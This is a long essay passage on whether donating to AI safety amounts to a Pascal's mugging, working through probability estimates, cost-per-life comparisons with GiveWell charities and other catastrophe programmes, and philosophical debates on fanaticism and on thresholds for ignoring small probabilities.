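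Karnofsky openly changed his view of arguments that defy common sense. In 2011 he had wanted strong evidence before accepting arguments that seemed absurd. By September 2016 he thought that simple, logical arguments with surprising conclusions generally deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw, because they often turned out to be valuable new ideas. He still thought it unwise to act on one without investigating it thoroughly. He had investigated when transformative AI might arrive in much more detail than what a grant could do about it.

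The main weakness of the 2016 case is that its sources of evidence were not very independent. In November 2011 GiveWell had argued that several estimates are worth much more than one if their errors are unrelated. Karnofsky based his forecast on four sources: surveys, trends in computing, his advisers' list of problems and his conversations with other researchers. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four would be worth only 1.6 independent sources. He gave the surveys and trends little weight, so the forecast depended mostly on a small group of friends. He also asked close contacts which technical problems were worth funding, so his evidence that useful work existed came partly from the same circle.

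He knew this was a danger, and he listed being in an "echo chamber" as a possibility among his main reservations. He thought his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views. He did not consider the problem fatal, and his April post had argued that a funder looking for hits should not put extremely high weight on avoiding echo chambers. The best ideas might come from the people whose values and ways of thinking were closest to his own, and excluding them could do more harm than the bias.

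Open Philanthropy asked to talk with 35 AI researchers it did not know well, and particularly sought out sceptics. By the time of the May post it had held 25 conversations, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Most of the researchers seemed generally supportive, though most had not thought much about the risks. The conversations made Karnofsky slightly more confident, but a couple of the researchers were highly sceptical, and he thought a few prominent researchers who declined to talk might be too.

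## The chance that a grant makes the difference

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast was about whether transformative AI would arrive. A donor also needs to know the chance that their money will prevent a disaster. That chance can be tiny even if the disaster is likely. Elliott Thornley's *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) illustrates this with a story ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe).

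In the story, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads if his victim hands over his wallet. The victim thinks there is one chance in a "bajillion" that the stranger is telling the truth, but the stranger says the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When the victim says this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger answers that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50 percent.

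He is right about the coin's odds, but they have nothing to do with whether he can control how it lands. The same would be true of an asteroid with an even chance of hitting the Earth. Karnofsky's reasons for denying that his case was a Pascal's mugging all concerned the likelihood of the event, not anyone's ability to influence it.

Thornley, a philosopher, thinks one person's chance of averting a catastrophe is "high, or at least high enough", so he does not conclude that working on AI safety is a mugging. His reasons are that the outcome is still undecided and that his readers are only about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. One reader added that policymakers are fairly easy to meet and already distrust large technology companies.

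Being a few introductions away from a president is a weak argument for a large probability of making a difference, because nearly everyone is that close, including people lobbying for the opposite policy. Thornley says his readers' chances are far better than one in a bajillion, but that would be true even if they were one in 10 billion.

### Multiplying the steps

The probability that matters to a donor is a product:

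chance that transformative AI arrives × chance that it would then cause a catastrophe × chance that the whole field's work prevents it × the grant's share of that work

The table below uses Karnofsky's 2016 estimates of the chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years. The other figures are illustrative, based on the assumptions that the field spends $1 billion in total and that every dollar contributes equally.

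| | Middling guesses | Low guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives | 10% | 1% |
| It would cause a catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
| The whole field prevents it | 10% | 1% |
| **Effect of the whole field** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Effect of a funder paying for 30% of the work | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Effect of a $1 million grant | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Effect of a $1,000 gift | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion |

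With the middling guesses, the factors concerning AI multiply to a probability of 1 in 1,000. For the $1,000 gift, dividing by the size of the field makes that a million times smaller, or 1 in a billion. Even if transformative AI and a resulting catastrophe were both certain, the chance that the gift prevented the catastrophe would be only 1 in 10 million.

The true increase might be smaller, because the steps depend on one another. People who are nearly certain of a catastrophe often think so because they think the problem is very hard to solve. Someone who is certain of disaster but gives the field only one chance in 1,000 of preventing it gets the same 1 in 1,000 as the middling guesses. So a high p(doom) can be a reason to expect less from a donation.

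### Small shares of a large effort

In a 2013 discussion of Salamon's estimate, Yudkowsky defended giving to a large effort even though each dollar contributes only a small share of it. He argued that this becomes Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome is improbable and people use the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

Suppose that a million people give $1,000 each to a field, and that together their gifts create a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Each gift contributes a one in a billion chance. If a million people instead hand their wallets to the stranger, the chance that he controls the coin is still one in a bajillion, because he is either lying to all of them or telling all of them the truth.

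One of Thornley's readers made a similar point by changing the story so that a bajillion payments together would certainly send everyone to heaven. Someone who refuses to make each payment because its effect is too small ends up in hell with everyone else, even though the payments together would have been a bargain. The reader acknowledged that humanity deciding to put more people to work on AI safety is different from one person deciding to do so.

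That difference matters to a donor whose gift won't influence anyone else's. If 999,999 other people are going to give anyway, the donor's $1,000 still has a one-in-a-billion chance of deciding the outcome. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the field as a whole has a reasonable chance of success, and shows that a single donor's chance can be small because each gift is a small part of the total, like one vote in an election. It does not show that the donor should accept the gamble.

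A critic of Yudkowsky also argued that a gift to the institute would save the world only if humanity would survive with the institute's work and perish without it. If another donor would have paid for the same work, or another group would have done it, the gift's share of the field's spending overstates its effect. GiveWell tries to account for a similar problem with health programmes by estimating what a programme's other funders would otherwise have done with their money.

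A large foundation can more easily treat the whole field's chance of success as relevant to its own decision. With the middling guesses, a funder that pays for 30 percent of the work, and whose money nobody would replace, has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe, though each of its $1 million grants has only a 1 in a million chance. The funder would be wrong to reject the grants one by one as too unlikely to matter, since it can decide on the whole programme at once.

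Another of Thornley's readers thought people who mention a high p(doom) are usually discussing what society should do, and assume that society could reduce the risk. Thornley accepted that assumption for the world or the US government. But he was thinking of individuals who worried that they were falling for a mugging, and he considered it "way too doubtful to leave implicit" that a high risk means one person can avert it.

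### A lower bound for $1 billion

To judge whether a gift is worthwhile, a donor needs an estimate of what money achieves. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (formerly Will Crouch) gave one in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future.

They acknowledged that there was "no hard quantitative evidence" about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Expert judgement tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1 and 10 percent. To be conservative, they assumed a 0.1 percent chance over the coming century. They also estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The reduction in risk is then

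0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000

If the effect is proportional to the money, $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, and $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. (Greaves and MacAskill also give 1 in 10 billion for a $10,000 gift, but in that passage they attribute the 1 in 100,000 reduction to $10 billion of spending, which would make the gift's effect ten times smaller.) At this rate, a $10 million donation would match the 1 in 10 million chance that Beckstead's swing-state voter has of deciding an election.

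Greaves and MacAskill think that the effect of a gift is approximately proportional to its size. Organisations working on these risks accept gifts of all sizes and would do more if they received more. A small gift would do less than its share if the work were effective only on a large scale. But they consider diminishing returns more likely, since sensible donors fund the best opportunities first.

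Greaves and MacAskill are less sure that an individual should act on a probability as low as 1 in 10 billion. They allow that such probabilities may be "problematically small on the individual level, but not at the social level". *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the probability at which people routinely take precautions at about one in a million. By Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, changing the risk by one in a million would cost $100 million.

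The estimate that $1 billion would prevent 1 percent of catastrophes is the hardest part to check. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation focusing on AI risk, was spending less than $30 million a year on it. A billion dollars would have paid for more than 30 years of grants at that rate, so nobody had seen what spending on that scale could do. Greaves and MacAskill also stressed that their argument depended on the work being neglected, so the estimate doesn't automatically apply now that the field has attracted more money.

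### The cost of saving people alive today

About 8 billion people are alive today. If $1 billion lowers the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 100,000, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each.

According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, its recent grants saved a life for an average of $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash incentives for vaccination and $5,500 with bed nets. Saving a life by preventing an AI catastrophe costs between 2.3 and 3.6 times as much at Greaves and MacAskill's bound. The gap is surprisingly small, given that their calculation was meant to be conservative and leaves out every future generation when used this way.

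The result depends heavily on the two inputs. With a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the bottom of the experts' range, the cost falls to $1,250 per present life, and AI safety becomes the better buy. At 10 percent it falls to $125. But if $1 billion prevents only 0.1 percent of catastrophes instead of 1 percent, the cost rises from the original $12,500 to $125,000. Greaves and MacAskill also describe assumptions they consider unreasonably pessimistic, in which the risk is 0.001 percent and $1 billion achieves a relative reduction of 0.001 percent. In that case, $1 billion would save less than one person alive today.

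Comparing deaths this way makes AI safety look somewhat better than it should. The 0.1 percent risk covers a century, and many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in that period. Some of the catastrophes Greaves and MacAskill have in mind might leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship. Most of the people GiveWell's top charities save are young children, who have more years left to live than the average person.

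For a donor who counts future people, AI safety can match GiveWell's charities without an astronomical future population. At the bound of 1 in 100,000, it does so if a catastrophe would eliminate between 18 and 29 billion lives, which is everyone alive today plus another 10 to 21 billion people. One of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios has 10 billion lives per century on Earth, so the next one or two centuries would be enough. Their estimates of the future population are far larger. At their lowest estimate, 10<sup>14</sup>, $100 saves the equivalent of 100 lives, and at their main estimate, 10<sup>24</sup>, it saves the equivalent of a trillion.

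The case for preventing some other catastrophes depends much more on future generations. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had cost $71 million by 2012, lowered the risk of extinction from an asteroid by at least 5 in 10<sup>16</sup> per $100. The whole survey therefore had about a 1 in 3 billion chance of preventing extinction, much less than the chance they give to $1 million spent on AI safety. They also used published estimates to calculate that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction from a pandemic by 1 percent.

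Open Philanthropy made its own estimate for pandemics. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst there, described a search for ways that a funder concerned with the long-term future could reliably spend a great deal of money. Her team considered paying for research, vaccine stockpiles and faster detection, so that the world could respond to a new disease within a month or a few weeks. They expected the world to develop this ability eventually, so the benefit would come from having it sooner and avoiding some of the risk in the meantime. They estimated a cost of $200 trillion per world saved, or a 1 in 200,000 chance of saving the world for $1 billion. Cotra called the estimate conservative and thought that AI work was more cost-effective at the time.

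*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an essay from the effective altruism community, applies the same kind of calculation to nuclear war. It assumes a 40 percent chance of nuclear war over 100 years, 5 billion deaths if one happens, and a cost of $25 billion to reduce the risk by 1 percent in relative terms. These figures imply a cost of $1,250 per life saved.

| Spending | Chance of preventing the catastrophe, per $1 billion | Cost per present life |
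|---|---|---|
| Preventing nuclear war | 1 in 6,250 | $1,250 |
| AI safety, at the lower bound | 1 in 100,000 | $12,500 |
| Faster responses to new diseases | 1 in 200,000 | $25,000 |
| Asteroid survey | 1 in 200 million | $25 million |
| Stronger health systems | 1 in 550 million | $69 million |

The figures for asteroids and health systems count only extinction, so they omit the people the spending would save from smaller disasters. Even so, nobody would choose either programme over bed nets just to prevent the extinction of people alive today. A donor who cares only about those people might also prefer preventing nuclear war to AI safety, because a war that kills 5 billion people is nearly as bad for that group as extinction. Someone who cares about the distant future has more reason to distinguish such a war from extinction, since survivors could rebuild.

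The two estimates for pandemics differ by a factor of more than 2,000, although the people who made them called both conservative. They cover different projects, but the difference still suggests that the answer depends heavily on the method. The asteroid figure rests on firmer evidence, since astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Telescope surveys for asteroids are also the best counterexample to the idea that a low probability of making a difference makes a project Pascalian, because funding one is not at all like paying a mugger.

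### What governments could justify spending

Governments can spend enough to make a much larger difference. Thornley and Shulman argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies spending a good deal to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that $32 billion a year would increase the chance of surviving the next decade by 1 in 200.

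In the United States, which has 340 million people, a 1 in 200 improvement saves 1.7 million lives in expectation. Over ten years the programme costs $320 billion, or about $190,000 per life. That is far more than GiveWell's charities spend to save a life, but US agencies routinely value preventing a death at $10 million or more when they set safety rules. By that standard, the programme would be worth its cost even if it were 50 times less effective than Thornley and Shulman think. If the programme improved safety equally for the rest of the world, the cost would fall to about $8,000 per life.

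This argument doesn't depend on future generations, and people take a risk of 1 in 200 seriously in ordinary life. Thornley and Shulman think voters could accept a policy based on the argument, and that such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on strong longtermism. But their figure covers several kinds of catastrophe, so it doesn't show how much of the money should go to AI.

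It also doesn't estimate what a private donor could achieve by lobbying for the programme. Suppose a $1 million campaign had a 1 in 10,000 chance of persuading the US government to adopt it. The campaign would then improve each American's chance of survival by 1 in 2 million, saving 170 lives in expectation at about $5,900 each in donated money. Thornley's remark about knowing someone who knows a president amounts to a claim that such campaigns have a reasonable chance. But the 1 in 10,000 figure is invented for this example, and the cost per life saved depends on it.

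### Grants that make things worse

So far, every figure has assumed that the money helps. Thornley's stranger can either fix the coin or do nothing, but a grant for AI safety might also cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. One reader of his post objected that most people in the field seem to think some respected projects are increasing the risk, and that they disagree about which ones. What counts is therefore the net change:

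chance that the grant prevents a catastrophe − chance that it causes one

A well-meant grant can backfire in several ways. Research that makes AI systems more reliable may also make them more profitable, and so lead to dangerous systems sooner. A training programme may produce researchers who go on to make AI more capable instead of safer. A clumsy political campaign may turn one party against regulation that both would have supported.

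Suppose that a grant has a 3 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2 in a million chance of causing one. On balance, it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in a million. If the chance of causing one is really 4 in a million, the grant raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in a million instead. An error of that size would hardly matter if the grant could only help, but here it changes whether the donor should give. When the two chances are close, a donor has to know both quite accurately to decide whether to give.

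Greaves and MacAskill consider it "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity". They may well be right, since people trying to make AI safer should succeed more often than they make it less safe. But the net effect could be positive and still be small. Suppose work on AI safety is 60 percent likely to lower the risk and 40 percent likely to raise it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is then a fifth of what it would be if it always helped, so a cost of $12,500 per life becomes $62,500. If the odds are 51 to 49, the cost is $625,000.

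Karnofsky's 2012 objection to the Singularity Institute was of this kind, since he thought its work was more likely to raise the risk than lower it. The same question can arise for grants that sound harmless. In 80,000 Hours' *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, Clancy discusses his report, which took him about a year, on whether a funder like Open Philanthropy makes the world better or worse by paying to improve science. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, gives the example of grants to replicate journal articles.

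Greaves and MacAskill suggest that donors who can't tell whether a project helps could pay for research into which projects work, or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. Either could be worth more than any project available now, if later donors use the research or spend the fund well. But research takes time, and if transformative AI arrives before the fund is spent, it may be too late for the money to help.

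## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

Suppose a donor calculates that a gift has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe and no chance of causing one. Calling this a Pascal's mugging is an objection only if some principle allows people to ignore a chance that small. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed such a principle, which was to treat very small probabilities as zero. This would explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play a coin game that usually pays very little but has an infinite expected value.

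### Proposed thresholds

According to the blog post *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon put the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000. This was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet, a Frenchman of the same century, used similar reasoning to set a threshold of 1 in 144,768. In the twentieth century, the mathematician Émile Borel chose one in a million, roughly the chance of a Parisian dying in a traffic accident on a given day. *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (Shafer 2024) lists Condorcet and Borel among many authorities who treated a sufficiently probable event as practically certain.

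Buffon's reasoning is weak because a man who ignores the chance of dying today usually can't do anything about it. He would take a free pill that removed the risk. A daily risk of 1 in 10,000 also adds up to about 3.6 percent over a year, which few people would ignore.

The philosopher Bradley Monton revived Bernoulli's proposal in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that, in some cases, maximising expected utility will very probably leave people needlessly poor and close to death, so they should discount very small probabilities to zero, however much is at stake. The blog post gives his threshold as 1 in 2 quadrillion, and the donor's chance of 1 in 100 million is 20 million times higher than that. But a forum *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen quotes Monton as calling the threshold "subjective within reason", so the figure is not a rule for everyone.

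### Dividing outcomes into smaller ones

The effect of ignoring probabilities below a threshold depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, from −1 to some very large number. Suppose there are 10 million equally likely results, from losing $1 to winning $9,999,998. The average prize is almost $5 million, but each result has only a 1 in 10 million chance. A player who ignores any probability below one in a million would ignore every result and see no reason to play.

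The player could group the results into broader outcomes, such as winning at least $1 million, which has a probability of about 90 percent. But then somebody has to decide which results belong together. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the example of an even chance of ten more years of happy life. The ten extra years could count as one likely outcome or as a huge number of slightly different lives, each very improbable.

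*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay defending thresholds, suggests grouping outcomes of similar value, such as those within a factor of ten of each other, but acknowledges that this fails for a game with two million equally likely prizes, each 100 times as large as the last. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that the difficulty is general. Anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which ones still matter, and some procedures readmit the improbable outcomes the threshold was meant to exclude.

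A threshold also makes people indifferent between two risks that fall below it, even if one is much more likely than the other, or equally likely but far worse (Barrington 2022, *Deontological decision theory*).

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better way to ignore small probabilities, called tail discounting. A person ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extremes, for example the worst millionth and the best millionth of the probability, except to break ties. In Pruss's game, this removes about ten results at each end, so the player gladly plays.

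But tail discounting doesn't let a donor dismiss human extinction. Kosonen argues that extinction is probably not among the very best or very worst outcomes, because better and worse futures each have a reasonable chance of happening. If the probability of extinction is 10 percent, a person who ignores only the tails still has to count a gift that lowers it to 9.9999 percent.

### Small risks that add up

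Gregory Lewis, whose Effective Altruism Forum essay set one in a million as a limit for everyday precautions, roughly estimates that failing to look both ways when crossing the road in Britain has about an 8 in a million chance of causing a serious injury. That is far below Buffon's threshold, so someone who applied the threshold to each crossing would never look. If they crossed once a day for 80 years, they would have about a one in five chance of a serious injury.

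Monton thinks people should consider repeated decisions together instead of judging each one alone, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this to seatbelts. The chance of dying on a one-mile drive is a few in a billion, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. A driver who considers all their drives together can therefore ignore tiny risks in general and still always wear a seatbelt.

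This is harder to apply when different people make the decisions. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many cheap defences that are each very unlikely to work. Suppose there are 10 million interceptors, each with an independent 1 in 2 million chance of stopping it. If everyone ignores chances below one in a million, nobody launches an interceptor, even though launching all of them would be more than 99 percent likely to stop the asteroid.

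Kosonen suggests that people should consider whether the group has a reasonable chance of making a difference. A commenter on the summary objected that a person who cares only about consequences has no obvious reason to consider the group's chances, since they usually can't choose what everyone else does. But this objection doesn't justify the threshold, because if each person applies it to their own interceptor, nobody will stop the asteroid.

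### The argument for fanaticism

Repairing the threshold leaves a more basic problem, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a story. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that works with a probability of 0.999. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

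| Trades made | Chance that the ticket works | Years of happy life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 1 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 693 | About 50% | 10<sup>693</sup> |
| 6,904 | About 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>6,904</sup> |
| 13,809 | About 1 in a million | 10<sup>13,809</sup> |
| 18,411 | About 1 in 100 million | 10<sup>18,411</sup> |
| 23,014 | About 1 in 10 billion | 10<sup>23,014</sup> |

The argument has two premises:

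1. Each ticket is better than the one before it.
2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. (Philosophers call this transitivity.)

Together they imply that the last ticket is better than the first. A person should therefore give up a certain year of life for one chance in 10 billion of a much longer life, even though this means almost certainly dying that night. The devil could make the chance as small as he likes by offering more trades, and he could start with any sure good. The conclusion is fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, however great, and any probability above zero, however small, that probability of some great enough good is better.

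The options are to accept this conclusion, refuse one of the trades, or give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas find all three unattractive and do not choose one. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022.

Fanaticism can require terrible choices. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) includes a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads will bring bliss to an enormous number of planets, and tails will bring fifty years of agony to everyone on Earth. Satan will repeat the offer every fifty years for a billion years, but the chance of the coin ever landing heads is unimaginably small. Pascal accepts because the expected value is excellent. The coin lands tails, and he tells Satan that he made the right choice.

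Giving up transitivity means preferring each ticket to the one before it but also preferring the first ticket to the last. The devil could then trade his victim through all the tickets and back to the first, charging a small fee for each exchange.

The remaining option is to refuse a trade at some point, as anyone with a threshold must. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million, but otherwise maximises expected value, would accept 13,808 trades and refuse the next, however many years the devil added. A low threshold gives little protection. With Monton's figure, the same person would accept more than 35,000 trades before refusing, and would by then have exchanged a certain year of life for about one chance in 2 quadrillion of a longer life.

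Refusing even one trade has odd consequences. Suppose someone thinks a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine that saves 1,000 people if a raffle with a 10 percent chance succeeds. An engineer changes it so that, when the raffle succeeds, it saves 10,000 people 99 percent of the time and 999 the other 1 percent. This seems clearly better. The engineer then changes the figures to 100,000 and 998, and so on. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who still thinks the original machine is at least as good must object to at least one of the changes or give up transitivity.

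An upper limit on value would explain why someone refuses a trade, since more years would eventually add almost nothing. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that, with such a limit, the value of helping people here could depend on distant events. If enough wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies, ending extreme poverty on Earth would be a trivial improvement.

The argument is less compelling for choices people actually face, because real payoffs can't keep growing tenfold. Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>52</sup> future lives allows only 52 tenfold increases from a single life, after which the probability is still about 95 percent. If the total increase were spread over 23,014 trades, each trade would raise the payoff by only about 0.5 percent and lower the probability by 0.1 percent. Each trade would still raise the expected value, but a cautious person could more easily refuse it.

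### Small changes to middling probabilities

Unlike the devil's victim, donors and voters seldom start with a certainty. Tarsney (2023) notes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that a voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning already, and one more vote raises it slightly. Similarly, humanity may or may not survive without a particular donation. People who object to long shots should therefore also prefer a sure benefit to a tiny change in a middling probability, however much is at stake.

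Tarsney proves that anyone who always has this preference will have circular preferences. Suppose a programme will save 1,000,001 people, and a manager can change it so that the number saved depends on a draw from a million equally likely numbers. The first change saves one more person if any number except 1 comes up, and a million fewer if 1 comes up. The manager accepts because they won't give up an almost certain benefit to avoid a one-in-a-million loss. The second change does the same with the number 2, and so on. After a million changes, the programme saves exactly 1,000,000 people whichever number comes up, which is one fewer than it would have saved originally, even though the manager preferred each version to the one before.

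An upper limit on value doesn't give this manager what they want either. If humanity is likely to survive and flourish, saving one more life adds little to a world that is already close to the limit. A person who accepts the limit may therefore prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving that life. Tarsney describes another rule, quantile discounting. People who follow it compare two options percentile by percentile and ignore an advantage confined to a small enough range of percentiles, so they always choose the sure benefit when the change in probability is small enough. But they will also accept the manager's whole series of changes.

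He recommends a middle position, in which people may have no settled preference between a sure good and a long shot. The manager could accept most of the changes and stop before the last one, since by then their earlier choices would commit them to refusing it. This allows a donor to turn down a long shot without being irrational, but it gives critics no grounds for calling it a mistake to accept one.

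### Safety rules and single bets

Lewis thinks people already act on very small probabilities and are right to do so. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and he estimates that such failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Buildings collapse perhaps once in a million years of use, or less often. People admire careful building inspectors, even though one careless inspection probably won't bring a building down. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of one hitting the Earth in a given century is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million.

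An aviation safety precaution is very unlikely to make a difference on any single flight, but a regulator who requires it on all flights can be almost certain that it will prevent some crashes. Suppose that a precaution prevents one crash per million flights and that airlines make 30 million flights a year. It will prevent about 30 crashes a year, and the chance that it prevents none in a given year is about 1 in 10 trillion.

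A donor trying to prevent one global catastrophe is in a different position. In the last section's example, a million gifts to a field had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success between them, so even together they would probably achieve nothing. Kosonen similarly points out that a standard argument for maximising expected utility, that it almost always works best in the long run, depends on which gambles come up and how often. In Pascal's dealings with Satan, maximising expected utility is almost certain to be the worst policy.

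Safety rules for aeroplanes and buildings therefore give little support to a single large bet. Asteroid defence is a better comparison, because it protects one planet from an event that will probably not happen in our lifetimes. Lewis concedes that people may be spending too much on some of these precautions. But he thinks any such mistake would be in how they weighed the costs and benefits, and that a one-in-a-million chance is not too small to consider.

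*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that wearing a seatbelt or helmet takes almost no sacrifice, so it doesn't show that people would make large sacrifices at the same odds. At Greaves and MacAskill's price of $100 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in AI risk, a donor gives up the chance to save about 20,000 people through GiveWell's charities. The size of that sacrifice is a good reason to ask how much the reduction is worth, but it doesn't support a threshold below which chances count for nothing, because a chance that counts for nothing wouldn't justify even a small sacrifice.

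### Which bets each position rules out

The table applies each position to the chance that a bet changes the outcome. "Allowed" means only that the probability isn't too small to consider, and the bet may still be a poor one.

| Position | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanaticism | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Buffon's threshold | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
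| Condorcet's threshold | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Borel's threshold | Allowed | On the line | Ruled out |
| Lewis's limit | Allowed | Allowed | Undecided |
| Monton's threshold | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sotala's rule, for a bet made once | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Lewis leaves the exact boundary open, but he thinks 1 in 10 billion could reasonably count as Pascalian. The last row comes from Kaj Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*. Sotala would ignore an event if a person could expect it to happen less than once in their expected lifetime. He would therefore ignore a one-off bet with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying off, but not if the person will have 1,000 similar opportunities. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a survey of such proposals, objects that people may want to make bets that will pay off only over many generations.

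The survey also reports Tarsney's suggestion that people may reject long shots with a probability below about 1 in a billion. His reason is that people are already very uncertain how much good the world will contain whatever they do, and this uncertainty can swamp the effect of a remote possibility. All three bets in the table have probabilities above that level.

The answers also depend on how much spending is assessed at once. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion of AI safety spending is just above Condorcet's threshold, but if a thousand donors give $1 million each, the probability for each gift is far below it. A critic who accepts the threshold would have to approve of the programme as a whole but reject every donation that funds it.

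## How well supported the probability estimates are

A donor can compare a probability with a threshold only if they have some idea what the probability is. In 2016 Karnofsky gave a number for only one step of his argument, estimating at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He left the rest to judgement. If even that number was a guess, his argument had little support. More than half of the 20 years have now passed, so people can start to check the estimate.

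### The nontrivial probability gambit

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) objects to a common way of defending bold claims about the future, which he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. A critic says that a claim is implausible and that nobody has produced much evidence for it. The defender disputes neither point, but replies that the claim surely has at least a 1 percent chance of being true, and that this is enough when the stakes are so high.

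His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity is passing through a few unusually dangerous centuries and will be much safer afterwards. People who think preventing extinction is astronomically valuable need to assume something like it. As the newsletter Future Matters explained in 2022, a high risk of extinction makes a vast future unlikely. If the risk stays at 20 percent a century, humanity will survive only four more centuries on average, and preventing one catastrophe leaves it exposed to the next. If the risk falls by a factor of 10,000, the average rises to about 50,000 centuries.

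The largest estimates require a very specific version of the hypothesis, in which the risk is high now, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to put the chance of all this near 1 percent, or even near 1 in 100,000. Most detailed stories about the distant future must be very improbable, because they contradict one another and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. He says he would readily give less than one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> to a made-up story in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever.

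The carols also show why naming a possibility is not enough. If one person can add a wonderful future to the calculation by giving it a small probability, another can add a terrible one, and both can keep adding more. Thorstad quotes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who gives Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future lives a 0.01 percent chance of being right. On that basis, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> saves 10<sup>28</sup> lives in expectation. The blogger then adds a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future with far more minds, and finally a chance of infinitely many.

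Each use of the gambit also reduces the expected value, by a factor of 100 if the claim has a 1 percent chance of being true. Longtermists may need several such claims, about future populations, the time of perils, and whether fanaticism is correct. If 12 independent claims must all be true and each has a 1 percent chance, the expected value falls by a factor of 10<sup>24</sup>, which cancels Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the number of future lives. Eight such claims would put the probability below Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion.

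### Yetter-Chappell's reply

Thorstad was answering *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, in which another philosopher, Richard Yetter-Chappell (2025), argues that an unlikely outcome can account for most of an expected value. Suppose that one account of the future has a 99 percent chance of being right and implies that a donation saves one life, while another has a 1 percent chance and implies that it saves a million. The expected value is about 10,000 lives, nearly all of it from the account that is probably wrong. A critic therefore changes the estimate very little by showing only that the second account is unlikely or that the case for it is inconclusive. The critic has to show that it is "vanishingly" unlikely, or that equally large stakes on the other side cancel it out.

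In an earlier paper, Thorstad had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive". Yetter-Chappell thought that neither judgment was enough to dismiss the hypothesis. He said in the comments under Thorstad's post that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that his 1 percent was an illustration for readers who already found the hypothesis credible. He accepts that people may give a claim a negligible probability if they sincerely believe it deserves one, which is how he would dismiss Pascal's mugger.

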